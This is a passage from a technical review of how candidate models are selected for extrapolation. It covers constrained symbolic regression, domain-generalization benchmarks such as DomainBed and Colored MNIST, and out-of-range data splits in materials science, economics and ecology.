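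On the magnetic and tyre problems, 34 and 36 of the 50 N4SR runs, respectively, ended with a network that outputs a constant. The medians for these problems must have been computed without those runs, because a constant could not reach such low errors. The selection rule alone does not explain the constant outputs, since the same rule gave a non-trivial network in 46 magnetic runs and 50 tyre runs when the training penalties had fixed instead of adaptive weights. A practitioner would notice a constant and run the method again, but the table does not account for the extra runs.

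Kubalík and colleagues conclude that the two selection rules perform comparably. They found no significant difference between the rules on any problem in the table, with p-values from 0.48 to 0.79. On the magnetic problem, however, the median extrapolation error was 3.7 times lower with the rule that uses target labels.

The test did not detect this because it used the combined error over interpolation and extrapolation points. The magnetic problem has 257 test points inside the training regime, where the data are noisy and every method's median error is between 0.056 and 0.059. It has another 200 outside, with noise-free labels computed from a formula. Reducing N4SR's extrapolation error to zero would lower the combined error only from 0.0437 to 0.0436.

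Another variant trained the network in one long round instead of many short ones. Its median extrapolation error was 0.00664 under N4SR's rule and 0.00063 with target labels, more than ten times lower. Yet the version with target labels was significantly worse than standard N4SR in the significance test (p = 0.016), because its combined error was slightly higher.

Even with a better measure, failing to find a difference would not show that the rules are equivalent. On the tyre problem, the difference between N4SR and the variant trained without properties was also not significant (p = 0.97), although the variant's median extrapolation error was more than twice as high as N4SR's. To show equivalence, Kubalík and colleagues would have had to set an acceptable difference in advance and show that the true difference was smaller.

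On the magnetic problem, selecting without labels raised the median error by 0.004, which is small compared with the force of about 0.33 that the best formula N4SR found gives at the edge of the training regime. On the resistors, the label-free rule had the lower median error with 500 points. When the network contained only the operations that the true formula needs, the label-free rule also did better with both sample sizes (0.011 against 0.015 with 500 points, and 0.083 against 0.093 with 10).

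Two features of the design make it hard to attribute these results to the constraint errors. Both rules rank networks by complexity first and differ only in how they choose between equally complex ones, so similar results may largely reflect the shared preference for simplicity. Each new round of training also starts from the best network so far, so changing the rule changes which networks training produces, and the difference between the columns does not measure selection regret alone.

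### Known outputs in the target regime

Two of the constraints on the magnetic force fix its value at the far ends of the target regime, at 0.001 on one side and −0.001 on the other. Because the force is also known to weaken with distance, the model has to connect the measured value of about 0.33 at 2.7 centimetres to the given value of 0.001 with a curve that only decreases, which is close to interpolation.

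The 2020 study used the same two values. Kubalík and colleagues explain there that the values are meant to make the force approach zero and need not be exact. A practitioner could know that the force approaches zero without measuring anything, so the constraints are a legitimate use of knowledge. But someone who knew only that the force weakens with distance would have less information, and none of the experiments leaves out the edge values to test how much worse the result would be.

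Other equality constraints also supply outputs. The rule for equal resistors gives the exact answer for every pair with r₁ = r₂. If the synthetic inputs include such pairs above 20 ohms, the rule provides correct labels along a line through the target regime. These labels come from theory and require no measurements. By contrast, *Development and Validation of a Physics-Guided Machine Learning Extrapolation Framework* uses actual target labels to tune a physics-guided method. It compares the method's temperature predictions just outside the training window with the exact solution and adjusts the method's settings until the two agree.

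### Training with properties and selecting with them

Both variants in the last two columns of the table select with target labels, so comparing them shows the benefit of training with known properties. Training with properties reduced the median error by a factor of about 4 on the robot and tyre problems, 9 on the resistors with 500 points, and more than 170 on the magnetic problem. Most of N4SR's advantage over ordinary equation learning could therefore come from better candidates.

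Kubalík and colleagues did not test training models without the known properties and then using those properties to select among them, although constraint errors can be computed for any model. They also did not select from the property-trained networks by complexity and validation error alone, so it is unclear whether including constraint errors in the selection rule helps. It may help little, because training has already pushed every candidate to satisfy the constraints.

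In the 2020 study, an ordinary genetic search never produced a formula close to the reference in 50 runs on the magnetic problem and 50 on the resistors, so using known properties to select among its formulas could not have found one. On the magnetic problem, interpolation error did not reveal this failure. The median squared error on held-out measurements was 0.00314 both for the ordinary search and for one version that used the properties. Over the whole operating range, the median squared deviation from the reference was 12.8 for the ordinary search and 0.00014 for the successful runs of the other version.

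However, those successful runs do not show that a practitioner would have chosen well. Each run returned a Pareto front of training error against constraint error, and Kubalík and colleagues used target labels to choose from it, taking the acceptable formula closest to the reference. In the better of their two versions, the search put an acceptable formula on the front in 27 of 50 runs on the magnetic problem and 16 of 50 on the resistors.

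They had no reference for their third problem, the air pressure in a laboratory fermenter. They kept only formulas that satisfied every property at all 40,000 grid points, then chose the one with the lowest training error. The ordinary search produced a passing formula in 13 of 50 runs, and the better version of the search that used the properties did so in 49. A practitioner could use this rule as it stands, but without a reference nobody can tell how well the chosen formulas extrapolate.

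Selection remains a weak point in the group's later work. In 2025 Kubalík and Babuška replaced the N4SR rule in their evolutionary version of the method. For each criterion, the new rule calculates the median of the best models found. It keeps the models that are better than the median on every criterion, then selects the least complex. They report that this rule "often overlooks models that perform notably better" than the one it selects. The median is also a relative standard, so a model can pass while violating a property if most of the pool violates it badly.

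The 2025 paper also reports much higher errors for N4SR than the 2023 paper, without explaining why. The median combined error is 0.075 instead of 0.044 on the magnetic problem and 0.094 instead of 0.006 on the tyre problem. Small differences between the 2023 variants are therefore weak evidence that one variant is better than another.

### Guaranteeing a property over a whole range

Synthetic inputs test a property only at chosen points. *Shape-constrained Symbolic Regression* (Kronberger, de Franca and colleagues, 2021) checks whole ranges using interval arithmetic, which replaces each input with an interval and computes limits on the output. Applying this method to a formula's derivative can prove that the formula always rises or always falls. The method can also reject formulas that have the required property, because it treats repeated uses of a variable as independent. For x between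 0 and 1, the true range of x − x² is 0 to 0.25, but interval arithmetic gives −1 to 1, so the formula would fail a test that its output is never negative.

One study compared formulas found with and without constraints based on known properties of the system. It used 42 data sets, counting noisy and noise-free versions separately. Constraints usually increased test error. A standard genetic search did better without them on 27 data sets, and a version that also fine-tuned coefficients did better without them on 32. But the test points came from the same region as the training points. When the researchers plotted predictions for friction plates beyond that region, the unconstrained formulas gave extreme values, while the constrained ones behaved as expected. A practitioner choosing by interpolation error would often have picked the unconstrained formulas. The only evidence on extrapolation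 is these plots, though, and some of the constrained formulas were constants.

The effect of constraints on accuracy depends on the noise. *Using Shape Constraints for Improving Symbolic Regression Models* (Haider, de Franca and colleagues, 2021) compared the best results with and without constraints on 13 physics formulas. Without noise, constraints lowered the interpolation error on two formulas and raised it on five. With 10 percent noise, they lowered it on twelve and raised it on one. An unconstrained genetic search violated at least one known property in 68 percent of runs without noise and 94 percent at the highest noise level.

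Haider and colleagues also withheld the outer part of each input's range, usually a tenth at each end, and report that constraints improved extrapolation. They derived the constraints from the true formulas, so every constraint was certain to hold in the withheld region. An engineer may believe that a force keeps weakening beyond the range of the data, but that belief may be wrong, and if it is, a constraint based on it would favour the wrong models.

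Counterexample-driven symbolic regression, which Bladek and Krawiec introduced in 2019, uses a logic solver to search for inputs where a candidate formula violates a known property. It adds any it finds to the data and evaluates later candidates on them. Kubalík, Derner and Babuška note that the solver is slow and in practice limits formulas to addition, subtraction, multiplication and division. Solvers that handle sines and logarithms are even slower, and they can report violations that don't exist or miss ones that do.

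### Physical consistency in recent work

*Symmetry-Constrained Language-Guided Program Synthesis for Discovering Governing Equations* (2026) builds units and symmetries into the grammar that generates formulas. The method's normalised error outside the training regime was 0.063, against 0.162 for PySR. This gain again comes from the search. If every candidate already has the right units and symmetries, these properties cannot help to choose between them. *Prior-Guided Symbolic Regression* (2026) also uses constraints during the search, to avoid "pseudo-equations" that fit noisy data but differ from the true law.

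*LLM-Guided Open Hypothesis Learning from Autonomous Scanning Probe Microscopy Experiments* (2026) addresses model selection in experiments that apply voltage pulses to a material and measure how far a region of switched electric polarisation spreads. Selecting by PySR's score gave a formula that depends only on voltage, although pulse length also matters. The paper proposes having a language model score each formula using a description of the variables, the experiment and the relevant physics. This can cover knowledge that is hard to write as an equation, but the score then depends on the language model's judgement instead of a measured violation of a known property.

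*Order of Magnitude Analysis and Data-Based Physics-Informed Symbolic Regression* (2026) adds a physics score to the usual Pareto front of error and complexity when comparing formulas for turbulent pipe flow. The score is a formula's worst result on four physical checks. The candidates with the best physics scores were much simpler than the most accurate one, but their training error was about 25 percent higher. The user must still decide whether to accept a poorer fit for better physical behaviour.

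## Benchmark experiments with whole domains withheld

An engineer who knows how a magnet's pull weakens with distance can check candidate models against that knowledge. People who classify scans or photographs rarely know anything so exact, but they often have labelled data from several domains, such as hospitals, cameras or drawing styles. Domain generalization means training on several such domains and predicting in another that contributed no training data.

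Benchmarks for this task withhold one domain at a time. PACS, for example, contains photographs, paintings, cartoons and sketches of the same kinds of object. A researcher trains candidate models on three of these styles, chooses one model by some rule, and scores it on the fourth.

### DomainBed and its three selection rules

Early papers on domain generalization chose their settings inconsistently, and some did not explain how. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz built a testbed called DomainBed to compare methods under the same conditions. They argue that a training method is incomplete without a rule for choosing its settings.

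The first version, from July 2020, covers seven image datasets and nine training algorithms. For each algorithm and hidden domain, they drew 20 random combinations of hyperparameters, which are settings such as the learning rate that the user fixes before training. They repeated the whole study three times with new random choices, which meant training 45,900 networks. They set aside 20 percent of each domain for selection and compared three rules:

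- Training-domain validation pools the set-aside data from all the training domains and picks the model with the highest accuracy on them. This is ordinary validation, and it assumes that the target resembles the training data.
- Leave-one-domain-out validation withholds each training domain in turn, picks the settings with the highest average accuracy on the withheld domains, and retrains with them on all the training domains. As noted earlier, it assumes a common distribution over known and future domains.
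- Target-label selection picks the model with the highest accuracy on set-aside data from the hidden domain. It assumes that someone has labelled some of the target data. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz allow it 20 queries, one for the final state of each network, and do not consider it a valid way to benchmark a method.

The table gives target accuracy, in percent, for plain training, which minimises the average loss on all the training domains together.

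| Dataset | Training-domain validation | Leave-one-domain-out | Target-label selection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colored MNIST | 52.0 | 34.2 | 58.5 |
| Rotated MNIST | 98.0 | 98.0 | 98.1 |
| VLCS | 77.4 | 76.8 | 77.8 |
| PACS | 85.7 | 83.3 | 87.1 |
| Office-Home | 67.5 | 67.3 | 67.1 |
| Terra Incognita | 47.2 | 46.2 | 52.7 |
| DomainNet | 41.2 | 40.8 | 41.6 |
| Average | 67.0 | 63.8 | 68.9 |

Ordinary validation beats leave-one-domain-out by 3.2 points on average, but about four fifths of that gap comes from Colored MNIST. On the other six datasets, the average gap is 0.8 points, and half of it comes from PACS. Even without Colored MNIST, ordinary validation is ahead for all nine algorithms, by between 0.2 and 2.5 points.

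Most of the benefit of target labels comes from two datasets, Colored MNIST and Terra Incognita. Terra Incognita contains photographs of wild animals from cameras at different locations, and selecting models with target labels raises accuracy there by 5.5 points. The candidate pools therefore contained clearly better models than ordinary validation chose, but validating on a withheld location did not identify them.

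All these numbers come from the first version. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz published a later version in 2021, with fourteen algorithms and 58,000 models. There, ordinary validation again does better than leave-one-domain-out, and target labels add 2.3 points to plain training. No algorithm improves on plain training by more than one point on average under any of the three rules. Yu (2024) points out in *Rethinking the Evaluation Protocol of Domain Generalization* that even this protocol can leak information about the target if researchers used target results to choose the range of hyperparameters.

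### Why Colored MNIST defeats leave-one-domain-out

Colored MNIST consists of handwritten digits in two colours. The task is to tell low digits from high ones, but a random quarter of the labels are wrong, so a model that classifies every shape correctly matches the labels 75 percent of the time. Colour matches the label in 90 percent of the images in the first domain, 80 percent in the second and 10 percent in the third. A model that learns from the first two domains to predict the label from colour will be wrong on 90 percent of the images in the third.

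The averages combine three tests, one for each hidden domain. The table gives the result of each test for plain training and for invariant risk minimization, a method that looks for features on which the same classifier works best in every training domain.

| Training method and selection rule | Colour matches 90% in target | 80% | 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain, training-domain validation | 72.7 | 73.2 | 10.0 |
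| Plain, leave-one-domain-out | 46.0 | 46.6 | 10.0 |
| Plain, target-label selection | 72.3 | 73.1 | 30.0 |
| Invariant, training-domain validation | 72.0 | 73.2 | 10.1 |
| Invariant, leave-one-domain-out | 49.3 | 49.5 | 10.0 |
| Invariant, target-label selection | 72.7 | 72.8 | 65.2 |

Both label-free rules fail equally when the third, reversed domain is the target. They differ only on the other two targets, where that domain is in the training data.

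When the first domain is the target, colour matches the label in 45 percent of the combined data from the second and third domains, so it is nearly useless for prediction. A network trained on both domains learns the shapes instead and reaches about 73 percent accuracy. Leave-one-domain-out validation never tests such a network, because withholding one of the two domains leaves only one to train on. Within a single domain, colour predicts the label better than shape does, so the network learns colour. A network trained on the second domain is then right about 10 percent of the time on the third, and one trained on the third is right about 20 percent of the time on the second.

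Good training settings therefore score about 15 percent in this validation. A network that has learned almost nothing scores about 50 percent, so the rule favours settings or early stages of training that produce such a network. Consistent with this explanation, most of the algorithms score close to 50 percent on these two targets under leave-one-domain-out. Withholding a domain removed the contrast from which the final model would have learned to ignore colour.

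Leave-one-domain-out validation has the opposite problem when the reversed domain is the target. A model that relies on colour scores 80 percent on one withheld domain and 90 percent on the other, because colour predicts the label in the same direction in both. Its accuracy then falls to 10 percent in the target, where that relationship is reversed.

### A method that leads only with target labels

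Invariant risk minimization was developed in response to this kind of reversal. When models are selected using target labels, its average accuracy on Colored MNIST is 70.2 percent, against 58.5 percent for plain training. When they are selected by validation on the training domains, its average is 51.8 percent, against 52.0 percent. A researcher who selected models only by target labels would have reported a gain of almost 12 points that a practitioner without those labels could not have obtained.

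Nearly all of that gain comes from the third domain. With invariant risk minimization, the pool contained models that reached about 65 percent there, but ordinary validation picked ones that reached 10 percent, a selection regret of roughly 55 points. This happened because colour predicts the label 85 percent of the time in the pooled validation data and shape at most 75 percent, so the model with the best chance in the target scores about ten points lower in validation.

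With plain training, even selecting the model using target labels gave only 30 percent accuracy, which is below chance. This is mainly a failure of the search, because none of the fully trained networks had learned to rely on shape. Leave-one-domain-out validation cannot fix either failure. When there are only two training domains, withholding one also leaves invariant risk minimization with a single domain and nothing to compare it with.

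### Validation in a domain closer to the target

A withheld domain could be more useful if the misleading cue were already weaker there. Zhang, Dullerud and colleagues (2021) tested this with medical records and chest X-rays in *An Empirical Framework for Domain Generalization in Clinical Settings*. They trained on some hospitals or regions, kept another only for validation, and used another as the target. Unlike in leave-one-domain-out, the validation domain stayed fixed and they did not retrain the selected model, so both selection rules chose among models trained on the same domains.

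The medical records come from intensive care units across the United States, and the task is to predict whether a patient will die in hospital. For one set of tests, Zhang and colleagues added a copy of the outcome to the inputs and deliberately made it wrong in some cases. The copy was wrong half the time in the validation domain, so it carried no information there, and 90 percent of the time in the target domain. Its error rate in the training domains varied from test to test.

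The table gives results for plain training. The score is the probability that the model ranks a random positive case above a random negative one, so random guessing scores 0.5.

| Task | Chosen on training domains | Chosen on validation domain |
|---|---|---|
| Intensive care, original data | 0.879 | 0.871 |
| X-rays, eight findings | 0.862 | 0.845 |
| X-rays, pneumonia only | 0.718 | 0.697 |
| Intensive care, copy wrong in 0–20% of training cases | 0.305 | 0.678 |
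| Copy wrong in 20–40% | 0.694 | 0.697 |
| Copy wrong in 40–60% | 0.865 | 0.865 |

With the most misleading copy, using the validation domain to choose the model more than doubled the score. A model that relied on the copy did badly on that domain, so validation revealed that reliance. Zhang and colleagues expected this because they had designed the validation domain to lie between the training domains and the target. The chosen model still scored far below the 0.871 reached without the copy, which suggests that plain training produced few candidates that ignored the copy.

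The validation domain barely helped when the copy was wrong in 20 to 40 percent of the training cases, although a better model was clearly possible. When the copy was wrong about half the time, relying on it did not help in training, and the two rules did equally well.

On the original data, the separate validation domain gave no advantage. Selecting models on the training domains gave the higher score in 19 of 24 comparisons across eight training methods and three tasks, usually by less than the variation between repeated runs. The intensive care data are a weak test of generalization, since a model trained elsewhere did as well in the target region as one trained there. The X-rays are a better test because a model trained on the target hospital's images did clearly better than one trained elsewhere. Even on the X-rays, using an extra hospital for validation did not improve selection for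 plain training.

A withheld domain is most useful when the misleading relationship that will fail in the target also fails in that domain. If the domain merely comes from another hospital, a different relationship may fail, or none may.

### Measuring what changes between domains

Ye, Li and colleagues (2021), in *OoD-Bench*, separate two kinds of change. In a diversity shift, the target has features that the training data lack, such as a new drawing style. In a correlation shift, the same features occur in both but have a different relationship with the label, as colour does in Colored MNIST. Write z for a feature that does not determine the label, p for the training regime and q for the target regime. Their measures are

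D_div = ½ ∫_S |p(z) − q(z)| dz,

D_cor = ½ ∫_T √(p(z)q(z)) Σ_y |p(y|z) − q(y|z)| dz,

where S contains the features that occur in only one regime and T those that occur in both. Each measure runs from 0 to 1.

For Colored MNIST with equally common colours and labels, the correlation shift is 0.1 between the first and second domains but 0.8 between the first and third. Someone with only the first two domains would measure a small shift and might conclude that either domain represents the next one well. Measuring the larger shift requires labels from the third domain, because the formula contains q(y|z).

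Ye and colleagues found that PACS, Office-Home and Terra Incognita mostly have diversity shift, while Colored MNIST and an altered set of celebrity portraits mostly have correlation shift. They warn that ordinary validation may be unsuitable for datasets with correlation shift, because a model can be very accurate in the training domains but have low accuracy in the target domain. They therefore used target labels to choose models for those datasets, and ordinary validation for the three with diversity shift.

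That choice suits a study of what each training method can achieve, but it means *OoD-Bench* does not compare selection rules or show what a practitioner without labels would get under correlation shift. Even with target labels, invariant risk minimization outperformed plain training only on the toy data, scoring 60.2 percent against 29.9 on Colored MNIST. On the portraits, it scored 85.4 percent against 87.2 for plain training.

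### Withholding a combination

Sometimes the target inputs differ from the training data only in how they combine familiar properties. A model trained on red cubes and blue spheres, for example, may have to recognise a blue cube. *Scalable Evaluation and Neural Models for Compositional Generalization* (Camposampiero, Barbiero et al., 2025) tested selection rules on this task using more than 3,600 trained models and five image datasets.

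The candidates were successive states of the same network during training. One selection rule was to pick the state with the highest accuracy on held-out images of combinations seen in training. The other was to withhold one combination from training and pick the state that did best on it. Both choices were compared with the highest test accuracy the network reached at any point.

Selection by ordinary validation ended 9.26 percentage points below that best state on average, and selection by the withheld combination ended 9.97 points below it. A weighted mixture of the two scores did no better than ordinary validation. The gap between the two rules is small compared with what both lost, so the result is stronger evidence that neither works well than that ordinary validation is better. A single withheld combination may also poorly represent the combinations in the test.

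The gap of more than nine points somewhat overstates the regret, because it is calculated from the maximum of many noisy test scores. Part of the gap is probably real, since Camposampiero and colleagues observed that states with good accuracy on new combinations often had not yet fitted the familiar ones well. Ordinary validation would reject such states. Giving more weight to a withheld combination could favour them, but might also favour a network that has learned too little, as on Colored MNIST.

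The wider experiments also included a harder test, in which the target contained attribute values that never occurred in training. Of all the tests, this is the closest to extrapolation beyond a measured range. Almost every model was perfect on familiar combinations, but none generalized properly to the new values on any dataset, which makes this a search failure.

### Sensor data and pretrained models

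The advantage of target labels is similar outside image classification. *HAROOD* (Lu, Zhu and Wang, 2026) trained 88,320 networks to recognise activities such as walking from body-worn sensors. The withheld domains were new people, sensor positions, datasets or time periods. Choosing models with target labels gave nearly 2 points more accuracy than training-domain validation, and the ranking of the sixteen training methods was largely the same under both.

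Lu and colleagues chose the best settings using the full test set, whereas DomainBed used a separate part of the hidden domain. The 2 points are therefore the most that better selection from the same pools could have gained. Lu and colleagues did not run leave-one-domain-out, so their results do not show whether withholding a person or a sensor position would have recovered any of those points.

Training-domain validation remains common. *One-Step Generalization Ratio Guided Optimization for Domain Generalization* (2026) uses it with pretrained image networks, and *Domain Generalization for Smartphone-Based Human Activity Recognition* (2026) uses it for phone sensors. Recent work with pretrained models gives some idea of how much performance is lost by selecting models this way.

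*Medical Image Segmentation* (2026) examined six searches over settings for networks that outline polyps, skin lesions and breast tumours. In five of the six, the setting with the best validation score was not the best on at least one test set from elsewhere, but many of the losses were tiny. For the polyp networks, two of the losses were 0.005 and 0.009 on an overlap score that runs from 0 to 1, both smaller than the study's noise level. Of the four learning rates tried, the one chosen by validation had the best average score across the three outside polyp datasets. Counting how often a rule misses the best model can therefore make the rule look much worse than measuring its regret does.

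Ordinary validation also had the lowest regret on the eight tasks from Zaveri described earlier, which used pretrained image networks. Zaveri then used those tasks to design a compromise rule. It keeps the 16 of 64 settings with the best ordinary validation scores, then picks the one with the highest score on withheld domains, calculated as average accuracy minus the spread between domains.

Zaveri fixed this rule before testing it on two new datasets, Terra Incognita and a set of images of car interiors. Across 14 withheld domains, it gained 0.10 points over ordinary validation, with a 95 percent interval from −0.69 to 0.96. It did better on five domains and worse on nine, ranging from a gain of 2.7 points at one camera location to a loss of 4.3 points in one car model. These results give no reason to prefer the more complicated rule, but they don't rule out a modest benefit or harm.

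An earlier experiment in the same study used a selection rule that weighted average accuracy over withheld domains and accuracy on the worst withheld domain equally. Compared with ordinary validation, this rule lowered target accuracy by 0.12 points on PACS, well within the uncertainty, and by 0.34 points on product reviews, where the interval excluded zero. It also required training three networks per setting instead of one.

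### How much a few domains can tell

Even if the known and future domains come from a common distribution, three or four domains are a small sample. Suppose model A is one point more accurate than model B on average over all possible domains, and the difference is normally distributed across domains with a standard deviation of three points. Model A would then have the higher average accuracy over three withheld domains about 72 percent of the time, and over nine about 84 percent. Adding thousands of images from the same three domains would not change the 72 percent figure.

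With these numbers, B would be more accurate than A in about 37 percent of new domains, so choosing A could still give a worse result in the one domain where the practitioner will use it. Ordinary validation has much less sampling noise because it uses many examples from domains the model was trained on, but it estimates accuracy on those domains rather than on new ones. The lower noise could explain why ordinary validation often does as well as leave-one-domain-out on real images, even though its assumption is less realistic.

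Leave-one-domain-out has another drawback when there are few domains. With three training domains, it evaluates each setting using networks trained on only two, and the best settings for two domains may differ from the best for three. Withholding one of ten domains changes the training data much less, but more domains help only if they differ in the relevant way. In Zaveri's test, each car model had nine others for training and validation, and the compromise rule still lost 0.25 points on average.

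*Unification and Optimization of Robust Supervised Learning* (2026) suggests a useful way to report such comparisons, which is to treat selection with target labels as the upper reference and calculate how much of the gap between it and ordinary validation a selection rule closes. On DomainBed without Colored MNIST, selecting plainly trained models with target labels gains 1.2 points over ordinary validation, while selecting them by leave-one-domain-out validation loses 0.8 points, so the share of the gap closed by leave-one-domain-out is negative.

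It is unclear how far these results apply to measured quantities that leave their training range. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz question the realism of some of their datasets, since anyone who needed to classify cartoons could label a few. In most of these benchmarks a domain is a category such as a style, a camera or a hospital, and the categories have no order, so none lies further out than another. With an ordered quantity such as temperature or load, a practitioner can withhold the data measured at the highest values and check whether candidate models fitted to the rest predict it.

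## Data splits in the sciences that imitate extrapolation

Researchers in many fields have a single dataset that isn't already divided into domains they could withhold. A materials scientist with a table of measured compounds, or an ecologist with a few hundred forest plots, can still build a substitute for the target regime by withholding a whole region of the data instead of a random sample. They can use this split to compare types of model or settings by refitting each one to the remaining data, but not to test a model already trained on the full dataset, because that training included the withheld labels.

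### Ways to cut a dataset

In forward cross-validation, the practitioner sorts the labelled data by one variable, cuts the sorted list into blocks, trains each candidate model on the lowest block and validates it on the next. They then add that block to the training data, retrain, validate on the following block, and continue to the end of the list. Finally, they choose the candidate with the lowest average error and refit it on all the labelled data.

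The sorting variable can be an input, such as load, or the output itself. Xiong and colleagues proposed sorting by output for materials, where the aim is often to find a compound with a higher value than any known one. But the highest measurements are high partly because of noise. If the measured outputs are normally distributed and noise makes up 10 percent of their variance, the top fifth lie, on average, 0.14 standard deviations above their true values. Even the true function would seem to predict too low there, and a model that overshoots would gain an unfair advantage.

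Meredig and colleagues introduced leave-one-cluster-out cross-validation for materials in 2018. The method groups data by similarity of inputs and withholds one group at a time, which keeps near-copies of a compound on the same side of the split. But tests by Li and colleagues on withheld groups of materials showed that some withheld clusters don't require extrapolation, and an average over all clusters hides the difference between these and the ones that do.

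Chemists who predict the properties of molecules often use a scaffold split, which puts all molecules with the same scaffold in the same set, either training or validation. A molecule's scaffold is its rings and the chains that connect them, without the side groups. Two scaffolds may differ by a single atom, so a scaffold that is absent from the training set can still closely resemble one in it. A time split trains on the molecules measured before some date and validates on later ones. It imitates a project's move to new compounds, but it tests only the changes that happened to occur in that period.

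For maps, spatial blocking divides the area into blocks and withholds all the measurements in one block at a time.

### A worked example

This example uses twelve invented measurements at x = 1 to 12, with y = 2, 6, 8, 8, 8, 10, 14, 18, 20, 20, 20 and 22. They follow a rising line with a wave added to it. The two candidate models are a straight line fitted by least squares and a local average, which predicts the mean y-value of the two nearest labelled points.

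Random cross-validation here takes its extreme form, which withholds one point at a time, and forward cross-validation uses blocks of four. The table gives mean absolute errors.

| Test | Local average | Straight line |
|---|---|---|
| Random, one point at a time | 1.17 | 1.59 |
| Train on 1–4, validate on 5–8 | 4.50 | 2.00 |
| Train on 1–8, validate on 9–12 | 4.50 | 1.38 |

Random cross-validation selects the local average, because averaging a point's neighbours captures the wave, which the line cannot fit. Forward cross-validation selects the line, which has an average error of 1.69, compared with 4.50 for the local average. When both are refitted to all twelve points, the local average predicts 21 for every x beyond 12, while the line keeps rising by 1.83 per step. If the trend and the wave continue, the error over the next four points is 2.3 for the line and 9 for the local average.

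### Comparing two kinds of split

The difference between the two errors can also help check a single model's assumptions. Saengkyongam and colleagues' method assumes that an action, such as a dose, has a linear effect on an intermediate quantity. They suggest cross-validating it twice, once with random splits and once with "extrapolation-aware" splits, in which the training and test sets cover non-overlapping ranges of the action. A much larger error with the extrapolation-aware splits suggests that a key assumption fails, and the practitioner might then try transforming the action, for instance by taking its logarithm.

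In the worked example, the local average's error almost quadruples between the two splits, while the line's error barely changes. But a gap in error between the splits can also arise because the forward split leaves fewer points and a narrower range to train on, and the absence of a gap does not show what happens beyond the last measurement. Saengkyongam and colleagues therefore present the check only as a way to falsify the assumptions, and they do not test it.

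In *Structural Regularization*, Mao and Zheng (2020) use a forward split to decide how far to trust a theory. They fit a flexible statistical model to economic data and penalise it for departing from an economic model's predictions. They have to choose the penalty's strength, λ. When λ is zero the theory has no influence, and when λ is very large the fitted model follows the theory.

Their procedure requires knowing where the target inputs lie, but not their labels. It sets aside the data nearest the target and divides the rest into folds. Each round trains on all but one fold and validates on the held-out fold plus the set-aside data, which is used for training only in the final fit. If the set-aside data is the same size as each fold, half of each validation set measures interpolation and half measures extrapolation, so the selection is a compromise between the two.

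Mao and Zheng tried this on simulated auctions. They trained models on auctions with 5 to 30 bidders to predict the winning bid from the number of bidders, then had them predict it for up to 50 bidders. The theory assumes that bidders are rational and that their private valuations are spread evenly. The table gives the mean squared errors outside the training range over 100 simulations.

| How the simulated bidders behave | Polynomial alone | Theory alone | Polynomial pulled towards theory |
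|---|---|---|---|
| As the theory assumes | 118.9 | 0 | 0.27 |
| Rational, but with unevenly spread valuations | 595.4 | 160.6 | 12.9 |
| Bids depart from the rational strategy | 18.6 | 98.1 | 817.8 |

Mao and Zheng write that their method had a much lower error than the polynomial in all three experiments, but their figures for the third contradict this. The average bias there was small and nearly all the error was variance, so the fits must have varied widely between simulations. Choosing λ by the forward split in each simulation did not prevent this. The auction results also don't include the same method with λ chosen by ordinary cross-validation, so we can't tell whether the successes in the first two rows come from the forward split or from the theory.

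### Materials with higher values than any in the data

People who search for new materials usually want an extreme value of some property, so it is natural to split the data by output value. Some popular models cannot predict values outside the range of their training data. Lee, Hattrick-Simpers and colleagues (2024), in *High-Tc superconductor candidates proposed by machine learning*, demonstrate this on a toy problem before turning to real superconductors. They generated data from y = 2x plus noise, trained on the lower values and tested on the higher ones. Boosted decision trees and kernel ridge regression, a flexible curve-fitting method, both fitted the training data better than linear ridge regression did. On the test data, neither predicted anything above the highest training value, whereas linear ridge regression's predictions kept rising.

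Trees fail to extrapolate because each tree returns a constant within each region of the inputs, so the prediction stops changing beyond the outermost split. The kernel method adds up terms centred on the training points. With the kernel Lee and colleagues used, each term fades with distance, so the prediction eventually falls back towards zero. They explain the failure by describing the method as a local average, which isn't quite right. Someone who knows how either model works can rule it out without any data split.

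A model that can predict values outside the training range can still be wrong. When Lee and colleagues repeated the exercise with y = 0.2(x − 5)², ridge regression could exceed the training maximum but predicted badly inside and outside the training range. A pool of these three methods would have contained no good model, which is a search failure.

They chose ridge regression for the real data, which covered 13,661 materials that become superconducting below critical temperatures between 0 and 250 kelvin. For each new material, they fitted a separate regression to its ten nearest neighbours. The average error was about 5 kelvin over the full range and about 15 kelvin for materials above 110 kelvin. The method also accurately predicted the record holder, at 250 kelvin, when they withheld it from the data, but this tested only one material.

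The search extrapolated much further. The version trained only on measurements at ordinary pressure had no training values above 135 kelvin, yet it predicted more than 250 kelvin for 64 materials and 316 kelvin for the top candidate. Lee and colleagues knew of no experiments on that material. Checks within the ordinary-pressure data only go up to 135 kelvin, so they offer little support for a prediction 181 kelvin higher.

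Loftis, Yuan and colleagues (2020), in *Lattice Thermal Conductivity Prediction using Symbolic Regression and Machine Learning*, split their data by the output value. Their dataset had 347 materials, and in some experiments they kept the top 20 percent of the conductivity range out of training. They conclude that extrapolation remains a key problem for both symbolic regression and ordinary machine learning. Before the split, however, they had removed every material with a conductivity above 120 as an outlier, to make the models easier to fit. Those materials would matter most in a search for exceptional conductors.

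Loftis and colleagues also doubt an earlier R² of 0.93, which came from training on 76 materials and testing on 19. They suspect that the materials were too similar to one another for a random split to be a very informative test.

Jablonka, Ongari and colleagues (2020) note in *Big-Data Science in Porous Materials* that, in screening, missing the best material can be worse than running one more simulation on a mediocre one. A practitioner who is screening materials should therefore check whether each candidate model ranks the best materials in the withheld block near the top, as well as its average error.

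### The dispute over maps

Ecologists have argued for years about whether spatial blocking gives a fairer estimate of a map's accuracy or a needlessly pessimistic one. Linnenbrink, Nowosad and Meyer (2026), in *Moving Beyond Spatial and Random Cross-Validation in Environmental Modelling*, review the argument and propose a way to resolve it. The choice of split can greatly change a map's reported quality. In one study of forest biomass in central Africa, R² ranged from 0.14 to 0.53 depending on the validation method. For a global map of soil worms, R² was 0.46 with random cross-validation and 0.19 with spatial cross-validation. For a map of a leaf trait, the corresponding values were 0.62 and 0.30.

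Blocking is useful because nearby places resemble each other. Field measurements tend to come in clusters, so a random split mostly tests a model right next to its training points. A model that has only memorised local patterns will score well, because the same patterns are in the test data.

Wadoux and colleagues replied in 2021 with "Spatial cross-validation is not the right way to evaluate map accuracy". If the plots cover the mapped area evenly, most of the map lies close to some plot, so withholding whole blocks tests the model on a harder task than mapping the area requires. In their simulations, blocking greatly overstated the error here. They recommend measuring accuracy on a proper random sample of the area, with random cross-validation as a possible fallback. But they too found that random cross-validation overstates accuracy considerably when the plots are clustered. The two sides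 mostly agree on the results but are considering different kinds of map.

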